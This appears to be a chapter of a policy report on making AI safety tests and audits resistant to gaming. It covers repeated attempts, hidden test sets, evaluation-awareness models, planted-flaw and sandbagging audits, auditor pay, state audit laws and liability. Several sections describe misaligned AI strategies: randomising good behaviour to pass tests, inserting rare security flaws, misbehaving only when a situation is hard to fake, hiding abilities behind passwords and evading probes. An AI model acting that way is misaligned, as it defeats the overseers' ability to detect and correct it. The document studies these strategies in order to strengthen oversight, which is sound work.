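### Held-out tests and repeated attempts

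A held-out test must not guide the choice between candidate models, but it can do so even if the developer never sees a question, because every verdict shows whether the latest version would pass. Suppose an unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing. The developer submits it, fails, makes changes that leave it just as unsafe, and submits it again. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is

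1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%

Real results would not be independent. Versions that share the flaw the test is meant to detect would tend to fail together, which lowers the figure. But the developer learns from each failure, so its later attempts may have more than a 5% chance of passing.

A developer can learn more about a test's answers from a detailed score than from a pass-or-fail verdict. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described how entrants in machine learning competitions can exploit such scores. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions that reports only total scores, an entrant can submit 400 sets of random answers, reverse every set that scored below half, and then answer each question by majority vote of the sets. The combined answers score about 69%, even if the entrant knows nothing about the subject. Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only when it beats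 the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. This keeps a leaderboard accurate, but a developer seeking approval needs only one pass, so the overseer also has to control the number of attempts.

To keep the false-pass rate at 5% across 20 attempts, the overseer would have to cut the rate for each attempt to about 0.26%. It could instead allow only two attempts at 5% each, which gives an unsafe system just under a 10% chance of passing. The limit has to cover a whole development project, or a developer could retrain the model slightly, rename it and start counting again. New questions for each attempt stop the developer from learning the old ones, but they don't lower the 64% chance of passing by luck, which already assumes that the attempts are independent.

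A strict limit on attempts penalizes developers who fail, find a real fault and repair it. The overseer could let them try again if they disclose their failures. Suppose safe systems pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 5%. Passing on the first attempt multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 19. If the same system fails once and then passes, the odds don't change, because safe and unsafe systems both produce that sequence 4.75% of the time.

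If the developer changed the system after it failed, the failure applies to an older version. The overseer has to judge whether the change removed the fault or the new version just passed by luck, so it needs to know what changed as well as how many attempts failed. An overseer that runs the test itself will know the number of official attempts, but not how often the developer practiced on similar tests in private.

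### Drawing the test at random

Secret questions help less if the developer knows what kinds of tasks will come up. If the overseer tests refusals only in English, the developer can neglect every other language even if it never sees the questions.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game in which an evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then picks the model with the best expected score. Their first theorem is that if a fixed, published set of tasks omits some that matter, then under any scoring rule there are circumstances in which the developer's best choice is worse for society than another available model. The proof adds a task outside the published set, supposes that a different model does it best, and makes the task important enough that this other model is better for society. This is a worst-case result, and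 the loss could be small if models that do well on the published tasks also do well on the omitted ones.

The alternative is to draw one task at random from a private collection. The developer doesn't know what the collection contains, so it prepares for everything it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss to society has a limit:

loss ≤ 4 × B × D

B is the largest possible difference between two models on a single task. D is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the real importance of the tasks. It is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have nothing in common. If ten tasks matter equally and the developer thinks the test will use one of only nine of them, each equally likely, D is 0.1 and the loss is at most 40% of B. The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee adds no information once D reaches 0.25.

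An evaluator can't draw a task it has never thought of. Random sampling encourages work on such tasks only because the developer wrongly believes that the evaluator might draw them, and that belief fades as the developer sees more tests. A score based on one task is also very noisy, so some unsafe systems pass. Testing k tasks at once divides the variance of the score by roughly k, but shows the developer k times as many tasks.

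In the repeated version of the game, the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test. The limit on the loss becomes

4 × B × m ÷ (m + n)

where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen and n the number that exist. With 400 tasks in existence, an evaluator who shows four per round has no guarantee left after 34 rounds. One who shows 32 per round has none left after five. These are upper limits, so the actual loss could stay much smaller.

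If the evaluator keeps finding neglected areas, for example through incident reports or reviews of its own coverage, and moves the test towards them, the loss eventually shrinks again. An evaluator that corrects its test quickly can risk showing more of it.

Truong and colleagues checked these predictions in a simulation. They used 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to estimate which of eight underlying skills each question requires. They then simulated a developer with a fixed budget to divide among the skills. The evaluator knew 90 of the 400 tasks, and those 90 covered only four skills. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills no matter how many tasks it saw. Under random sampling, a developer aware of all eight skills came close to the best outcome for society if it had enough tasks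 to practise on. Over 200 rounds, the loss grew with the number of tasks shown, unless the evaluator corrected its test.

The experiment uses real questions and answers, but its developer is simulated and behaves according to the theory, and MMLU-Pro doesn't measure safety. Correction may also be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of public benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers published hundreds every year. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't check a private test. An overseer could partly make up for this by publishing tasks it no longer uses.

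### Tests that a system cannot tell from real use

Private tasks leave the developer uncertain, but a system that can tell when it is being tested can still behave well on new questions. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines what an overseer could achieve by hiding from the system whether a task is real or a test.

In the model, a system is either aligned or misaligned, and the overseer can't see which. The overseer sets N tests and deploys the system only if it acts well in all of them. The tests look identical to the real task, and the system remembers none of them, which a developer could arrange by starting a fresh copy each time. Because the system can't tell whether it is being tested, it acts well with the same probability p in every test and after deployment.

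A misaligned system gets a payoff of R if it acts badly after deployment, −1 if it acts well after deployment, and 0 if the overseer rejects it. Its expected payoff is

pᴺ × [R × (1 − p) − p]

which is highest when

p = N ÷ (N + 1) × R ÷ (R + 1)

The overseer would reject the system if it always acted badly, but if it always acted well, it would be deployed and end up doing what it least prefers. Its best strategy is to choose at random between acting well and acting badly, which helps the overseer in two ways. The system sometimes acts badly in a test and gets caught, which Chen and colleagues call the screening effect. If it passes, it still acts well some of the time, which they call the disciplining effect. The table shows both effects for R = 9.

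| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned system passes them all | Chance that it acts well once deployed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 13% | 82% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 86% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 88% |

A misaligned system that could recognise the tests would always pass them and never act well afterwards. In this example, p stays below 90% however many tests there are, so enough tests will catch almost every misaligned system.

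The overseer could also use a softer rule, with a pass mark of slightly under 90% good behaviour across the tests. With many tests, a misaligned system would act well about that often and be deployed. This rule suits an overseer who gains a lot from good actions and loses little from bad ones. If one bad action did as much harm as 100 good ones did good, the overseer would need good behaviour at least 99% of the time, and would do better to screen out misaligned systems.

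Chen and colleagues also consider a system that remembers its tests but doesn't know how many there will be. Testing such a system works only if the overseer commits to a random schedule, which sometimes means deploying a system it still distrusts. They prove that an overseer who can change its mind gains nothing from the tests. If the system doesn't remember earlier tests, the overseer can screen it without this commitment.

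A system that misbehaves only rarely is harder to catch. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests and then does 10,000 real jobs. A misaligned version gains from every job in which it inserts a security flaw, and is indifferent between writing secure code and not being deployed. If it inserted flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. If it can choose the rate, its best choice is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and when it passes, it inserts about ten flaws on average in the real jobs.

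An overseer who initially saw a 50% chance that the assistant was misaligned should still see a 27% chance after it passes. Doubling the number of tests would halve the number of flaws but hardly change the 37% chance that a misaligned assistant passes. Whether ten flaws in 10,000 jobs are tolerable depends on how much damage one flaw can do.

The model also assumes that the overseer recognises bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could do harm that looks like good work, and would then pass even perfectly realistic tests.

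Chen and colleagues prove that even when a system has partial clues about whether it is being tested, enough tests will still screen out misaligned systems if every clue that might appear in real use can also appear in a test. The method fails when some clues appear only in real use. Suppose 1% of the coding assistant's real jobs contained unmistakable proof that they were real. The misaligned version would do best to write secure code everywhere else, so it would pass any number of tests and then insert about 100 flaws in real use.

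A capable system might not need proof that its situation is real, because it could estimate how hard the situation would be to fake. A short message that offers a chance to misbehave is easy to write, so the system should suspect a test. A company's internal research records, consistent with one another and open to any search, would take more work to invent than most testers could manage. The system could behave well whenever a fake would be easy to make and misbehave only when it would be very hard. Tests might then be least convincing for the work where a misaligned system could do the most damage, because that work tends to require a lot of real information. This is a conjecture, since nobody has established how the effort needed to build a convincing test grows with the difficulty of the task.

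Testers can save effort by building tests from real work. A developer that already uses its model for research has real files and tasks, while an outside tester would have to invent them. But the test must not have real consequences, and the changes that prevent them may reveal that it is a test. For example, if a tester reuses a grant application after its deadline, the date may reveal to the system that it is being tested.

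An overseer can check how realistic its tests are. In March 2026, Anthropic described a "realism win rate", which measures how distinguishable its audit conversations are from real use, and studied how the rate changes when the auditor gets real deployment resources. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and examined whether they could tell evaluation from deployment. Such checks would have to be repeated for each new model, because a more capable one may detect differences that earlier models missed.

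### Planting flaws to see whether auditors find them

Most estimates of a false-pass rate depend on assumptions about how unsafe systems behave, whereas planted-flaw tests measure it directly.

Some results are encouraging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective of a model that had learned to exploit its reward. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic researchers, July 2025) reports that an AI agent holding hundreds of conversations with each model found seven of ten planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit methods. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but the saboteurs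 had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

The samples are also small. Auditors who miss 60% of such models would still catch three out of three about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5%, an overseer would need to see them catch 59 in a row. An overseer who starts out 90% confident that a system is safe, and wants to meet the 0.1% risk threshold mentioned earlier, would need to see about 330 in a row.

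Auditors did much worse against people who were trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors tried to identify models that hide their abilities. One team produced five models. Some performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password, and the others were harmless. The team trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model. It also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

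The auditors had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and probe the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed an underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. If they had declared every model harmless without examining any, they would have classified three correctly.

In a second phase, they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer revealed the underperforming model they had missed, because its scores rose sharply. They still classified only two of the five correctly. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

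Training on one correct answer restored the full ability of every underperforming model. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible underperformance before measuring a model's capabilities, instead of relying on auditors to detect it. This would help an overseer who needs to know what a system can do, though models locked with a password may respond to training more easily than models that underperform for other reasons. The study tested one team of auditors on ten models, including those in an easier practice round, which is too small a sample to estimate an error rate.

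AuditBench has many more models, 56 in all. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it, and then trained the models to avoid confessing, also in two ways. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

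| Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| With the best tool, a second AI model that writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The hardest models had learned their behaviour from conversations and had received a direct penalty for confessing. On these models, no tool raised the agent's success by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary conversation.

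Sometimes the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model became far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries given to the agent described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. Overseers therefore can't assume that auditors with better tools will find more flaws.

These success rates don't convert directly into false-pass rates, because an auditor might reject a model for a good reason without naming the planted behaviour. But ten guesses are generous. Someone picking ten at random from the list of 14 behaviours would succeed 71% of the time, though the agent didn't have the list. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark also can't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model.

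Researchers have begun to plant flaws in research as well as in models. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave human auditors records of AI safety experiments, some sabotaged to reach a wrong conclusion. The auditors struggled to catch the sabotage, even though they could use AI assistance and had five guesses at the cause.

The largest doubt is whether planted flaws resemble the ones that training produces by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues say theirs may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be harder to catch than accidental cases, because the underperformance was trained in directly and never had to appear in the models' reasoning. Nobody knows which effect is larger for a real frontier model. In AuditBench, the average success rate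 on the hardest group of models was less than half that on the easiest, which is reason enough to distrust a single figure. The two groups differed in how the researchers planted the behaviour and in how they trained the models not to confess it.

Developers could also game this kind of test. If an overseer accepted auditors who found 90% of planted flaws, a developer who chose the flaws could plant easy ones. Auditors could practise on the same kinds of flaw until they did well. To prevent this, the overseer would need to plant new kinds of flaw and keep them secret.

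### Evidence about training and about the model's internals

An overseer can also ask how the developer trained a system, or examine the system's internals. Hubinger's proposal to judge whether a developer understands its model relies on such evidence. Developers already use some of it. For example, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on what the model's training rewarded and on the risk that training had contaminated the tests.

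The main attraction of examining training records is that a system can't change them by behaving well in a test. If the records show that training repeatedly rewarded deception, the overseer has a reason to worry even when every test result is good. Complete records would also show how many candidates the developer trained and how it chose between them, which the overseer needs to know to correct for repeated attempts.

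A clean training record is weaker evidence of safety than a bad one is of danger, because nobody can yet predict a model's behavior from a description of its training. The record can also be wrong, as when Anthropic's graders read the reasoning of several models before the company noticed.

Rules about training can become targets, just as tests can. If an overseer forbids training against a monitor, a developer can train ten versions without it and submit the one the monitor flags least. This complies with the rule but still selects for models that the monitor misses. If the overseer extends the rule to cover selection, the developer might filter the training data with the monitor instead. Each new rule also adds paperwork, which carries the risk already seen in the Nimrod safety case.

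Evidence from a model's internals has so far been of limited help in audits. In AuditBench, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the milder training against confession, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models given the stronger training. The tools helped more in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 attempts with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable topics, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts with tools that used only the model's text.

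In Taylor and colleagues' contest, a probe correctly flagged an underperforming model that the other methods had missed, but it also raised false alarms about harmless models with odd habits. Those habits had been planted, and a dishonest developer could do the same to teach auditors to ignore the probe. The training experiments described earlier showed that a model can also learn to evade a probe when the probe's output affects the reward. Kovařík and colleagues expect that advanced systems might learn to make internal evidence less informative, though they say this could be harder than behaving deceptively on an ordinary test.

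An overseer can test a developer's understanding by asking it to predict how its system will behave in situations that the overseer picks afterwards. A developer who has only prepared for a known test should do badly at this. But if a system refuses 98% of dangerous requests, a developer who always predicts a refusal will be right 98% of the time without understanding the system. The overseer would have to choose cases in which similar systems behave differently, and compare the developer's predictions with those of someone who had seen only the public test results.

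## Who tests, who pays and what follows a pass

Even a well-designed test needs a tester who is willing to report a failure. European carmakers paid the facilities that ran their fuel tests, and most plans for auditing AI would have developers pay their auditors too. The best evidence on how such payments affect audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

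Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were usually higher, and some apparently never took the readings they reported.

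The researchers then tried a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development projects, 233 plants entered the new system and the rest carried on as before. The researchers chose the 233 at random and randomly assigned an auditor to each. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit. An independent agency repeated the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

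Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. That is a modest fall, but the reform changed only how auditors worked, not the pollution limits.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants in the new system got the first three at the same time. The bonus came a year later, but auditors had time by then to learn that the repeat visits really took place, so comparing the two years doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

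A hypothetical example shows why any of the changes might have worked alone. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year in profit from one client and expects to keep that client for five more years, but only if it reports a pass. Reporting a failure then costs the auditor $1 million. If a false pass has only a 5% chance of being discovered, the auditor gains by lying unless discovery would cost it more than $20 million. Repeat visits that catch half of all false passes lower that figure to $2 million. Random assignment removes the $1 million loss, because the client no longer decides whether the auditor gets more work.

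Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy for AI, though few organisations are competent to audit a frontier model. Repeat visits are harder to copy. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same chimney and get close to the true figure. A second AI auditor could rerun an evaluation and catch results that the first had invented or left out, but if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, both auditors would get misleading results.

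Models with planted flaws could fill some of this gap, because the people who planted the flaws know what auditors should find. An overseer could slip these models in among the real audits and base the bonus on how accurately auditors judge them. It would also have to include harmless models, or auditors would earn the most by failing everything.

### Certifiers that developers choose

Several American proposals would have governments license private organisations to judge whether AI developers meet safety goals. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls such arrangements "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a version called "private governance", which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters usually call the private bodies independent verification organisations.

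The case for private certifiers is that legislators and government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date. Certifiers work closer to the technology, and competition between them should keep their methods current.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* accepts that governments have this problem but objects to letting developers choose and pay their certifiers, as most of these proposals would. A certifier with high standards may then lose business to one with lower standards.

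This objection is strong because competition tends to improve whatever customers are paying for. Certifiers will compete to be thorough if developers want a thorough inspection, perhaps because their own customers insist on one, but they will compete to be quick and lenient if developers mainly want a certificate. Even if every certifier were honest, a developer who could approach several and keep the failures quiet would give an unsafe system more chances to pass.

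The Institute would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Suppose an insurer covers $10 billion of damage and estimates a 1% chance of having to pay it. It must charge at least $100 million to break even. If the developer can show that the chance is only 0.1%, the premium can fall by $90 million. The developer still chooses its insurer and still gains by making its system look safer than it is. But an insurer has less reason than a certifier to win a client's loyalty by accepting weak evidence, because it can expect to lose money on the policy if it does.

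Insurance works best for harms that occur often enough to price. An insurer with no record of AI catastrophes would have to guess the 1% figure, and a careless insurer could collect premiums for years before its first claim.

### Paying private regulators to stay alert

If the government paid private regulators, it would still have to decide what to reward. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled this choice in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) using evolutionary game theory. In their model, companies and regulators gradually copy the strategies that earn the most.

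Bova and colleagues warn that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can backfire, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely their regulator inspects them. Suppose close inspection costs a regulator $2 million a year, and the company behaves safely whenever it expects close inspection. A regulator that inspects closely then catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses $2 million, while one that doesn't also earns nothing but spends nothing. Raising the bounty doesn't help, since the regulator that inspects closely never collects it. Regulators therefore stop inspecting closely, and companies then stop behaving safely.

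Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. If the payment is $10 million and being alert costs $2 million, an alert regulator keeps $8 million. A lazy regulator overseeing an unsafe company keeps the full $10 million, but loses all of it if the government discovers the failure. Being alert is therefore worthwhile if the government discovers more than 20% of such failures.

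The Gujarat bonus avoided the fault in the bounty scheme in another way, by rewarding accuracy, so an auditor could earn it without finding a polluter. The theoretical model has no data on real regulators, but the Gujarat results support its general claim that how inspectors are paid can change what they report. In both cases somebody has to check the inspectors' work, and a government that can't recognise an unsafe AI system won't know when a private regulator has missed one.

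### What auditors would need to see

Independent auditors can still be fooled if the developer decides what to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors secure access to the model's internals and training process, and to the company's use of computing power, governance records and staff. To protect its secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the auditing team, on its own premises. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model used only internally can still do harm.

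Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence the results deserve. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. The paper considers this the highest level of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At the second level, which the paper recommends soon for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and take fewer of the company's statements on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper says that nobody can yet perform audits at the top two levels.

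For now, an overseer should assume that a developer determined to mislead its auditors might succeed. Laws can punish deception afterwards, but an audit can't rule it out.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could turn into checklists. They want auditors to set their own measures instead of confirming ones the company picked, to widen an audit when something unexpected turns up, and to protect their criteria against gaming. They propose a body to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They would have auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies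 they audit, but they would not delay their wider plan until those methods are ready.

No trial like the one in Gujarat has tested these recommendations on AI companies. Some of their authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from more auditing.

### What current rules require

American states have begun to write rules for AI auditors. The table compares three new laws and a pilot scheme.

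| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What a false pass can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Fines for a developer that broke the Act, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; none for the auditor |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may pay market rates, whatever the result | The verifier may lose its state designation for misconduct or poor work |
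| California AB 1405 | Left open | The client may pay reasonable fees | The auditor may lose its registration if it broke the rules |
| Connecticut's pilot | Usually the company | Usually the company | The company can still face liability in court |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build very large models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Comparable laws in California and New York don't require an audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois law, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor's pay can't depend on its findings, but a developer that dislikes those findings can still hire a different auditor the following year.

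The audit covers whether the developer complied with the Act, including its own published safety framework. It doesn't assess whether a model is safe, and nobody has to approve the model before release. The easiest way to pass is therefore to promise little. A developer could follow one of the weak frameworks that Stelling and colleagues found and still get a clean report. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer publishes the report with redactions and may also redact the copy it sends to the state.

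The fines are small compared with what a release can be worth. If a model earns its developer $1 billion, the threat of a $1 million fine reduces the expected earnings by only 0.1%, even if the state is certain to discover the violation. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws could cost far more than the fine.

California's approach is voluntary. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, but it does not require developers to use one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary. The Institute for Law and AI's essay says SB 813 failed, but the governor signed an amended version on 9 September 2026.

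The amendments to SB 813 removed the main reward for passing. The original bill would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

The original version would have made a false pass more valuable. Suppose a developer expects a 2% chance of having to pay a $10 billion claim, an expected cost of $200 million. If the presumption defeated half of such claims, a certificate would be worth $100 million. A developer with an unsafe system would then have a strong reason to game the assessment or look for a lenient certifier. The final version reduces that temptation but also gives developers less reason to volunteer.

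California's other law regulates the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors can't check their own work, and the report must describe its limitations, including any important evidence the auditor couldn't see. People who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months can't work on the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later can still have a reason to be lenient.

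Connecticut's pilot covers a different kind of safety. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) official analysis of an April draft, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The governor signed the bill in May. The Institute for Law and AI says certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it, and that developers typically select and pay the certifier in such schemes. It adds that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers.

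None of the state schemes assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common pool. Illinois could move towards the Gujarat system by collecting audit fees from large developers and paying the auditors itself. It already has to charge these developers for the cost of administering its law, so it could collect the audit fees in the same way.

The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it sets no legal penalty for a false pass. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Evaluators inside a company might see failed tests, discarded versions of a model and last-minute changes to training that a developer can leave out of a report. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company normally decides whom to admit and on what terms. Even evaluators paid by someone else may hesitate to publish a damaging finding if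 the company could then end their access.

### Making the reward depend on what happens later

An overseer can also reduce the gain from gaming an approval standard by holding back part of the reward. With a limited first release, the developer earns the rest only if the overseer later allows wider use. If the overseer can withdraw a model, the developer risks losing its future earnings from that model. A developer held liable may also have to give up money it has already made.

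Suppose full approval is worth V, the developer gets a share a of it immediately, and an unsafe system has a probability h of causing visible harm before the rest is due. If visible harm cancels the rest, an unsafe system that has passed can expect to earn

V × [1 − (1 − a) × h]

In this example, V is $1 billion and a is 20%. Making the system safe costs $300 million, gaming the test costs $20 million, and either guarantees a pass. A developer that receives the full reward at once nets $980 million by gaming the test and $700 million by making the system safe. The table shows what happens if it has to wait for 80% of the reward.

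| Chance that an unsafe system causes visible harm in time | Profit from gaming | Profit from making the system safe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $260 million | $700 million |
| 35% | $700 million | $700 million |
| 1% | $972 million | $700 million |

Waiting works well if unsafe systems usually cause visible harm, but it changes almost nothing if they do so only 1% of the time. Even if the overseer held back the entire reward, gaming would be more profitable whenever the chance of visible harm was below 28%. The staged contracts of Chugg and colleagues have a similar limit, since they can respond only to evidence that somebody collects.

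A staged release also limits the damage while the overseer is learning. Suppose a system fails seriously once in every 100,000 uses. A first stage of 300,000 uses would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure and would cause three on average. Going straight to a billion uses would cause an average of 10,000 failures. This assumes that people notice failures quickly and that the system behaves the same way at both stages, but a system that waits for more access before misbehaving would do well in the first stage.

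Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that a new release or a serious incident should prompt another review. This would stop a developer from relying on an old pass after changing the model.

### Finding out about harm

All these arrangements depend on the overseer hearing about incidents. The Illinois Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also submit reports, and the Act protects employees who disclose serious dangers.

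The definition is narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries and disasters that harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count only under the deception clause, even though that attack harmed another company.

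Once incidents cost developers money, developers have a reason to game the number of reports as well as other results. The developer runs most of the monitoring, much as European carmakers help to collect their own fuel readings. It could look less carefully for incidents or classify one as part of a test. Reports from customers, employees and outside researchers are therefore valuable even when they duplicate the developer's own.

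The overseer also has to act on what it learns. The Illinois Act lets the state's Attorney General seek fines but has no procedure for withdrawing a model. Withdrawing a model becomes harder as more customers depend on it, and copies can't be recalled once the weights have been published or stolen.

### Harms that are rare, late or permanent

Large enough damages can in principle make up for a low chance of harm. In the last row of the table, gaming is $272 million more profitable than making the system safe. With a 1% chance of harm, damages would have to be about $27 billion to remove that advantage, and the developer would have to be certain that a court would award them.

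A company worth $10 billion can't pay $27 billion. It can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $100 million, and gaming remains more profitable. Compulsory insurance could raise the limit, but insurers can run out of money too, especially if the same fault causes damage in many places at once.

Delay weakens liability further. If the harm appears after 15 years and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a dollar of damages counts as 24 cents today. The $27 billion would have to rise to about $114 billion to have the same effect. After 15 years, the managers who made the decision may also have left, and the victims may struggle to prove which system was responsible.

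Some harms are also permanent. Damages can compensate people for lost property, but they can't bring anyone back to life, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left to enforce them. For such harms, the threat of having to pay damages is useful only if it helps prevent the harm.

Overseers could instead tie rewards to warning signs that occur more often than disasters, such as a model's attempts to leave its test environment or switch off monitoring. This would raise the chance of seeing an event within a useful time, which the calculation depends on. But developers would also have a reason to train models not to show the warning signs, so overseers would need independent access to check whether the danger had fallen too.
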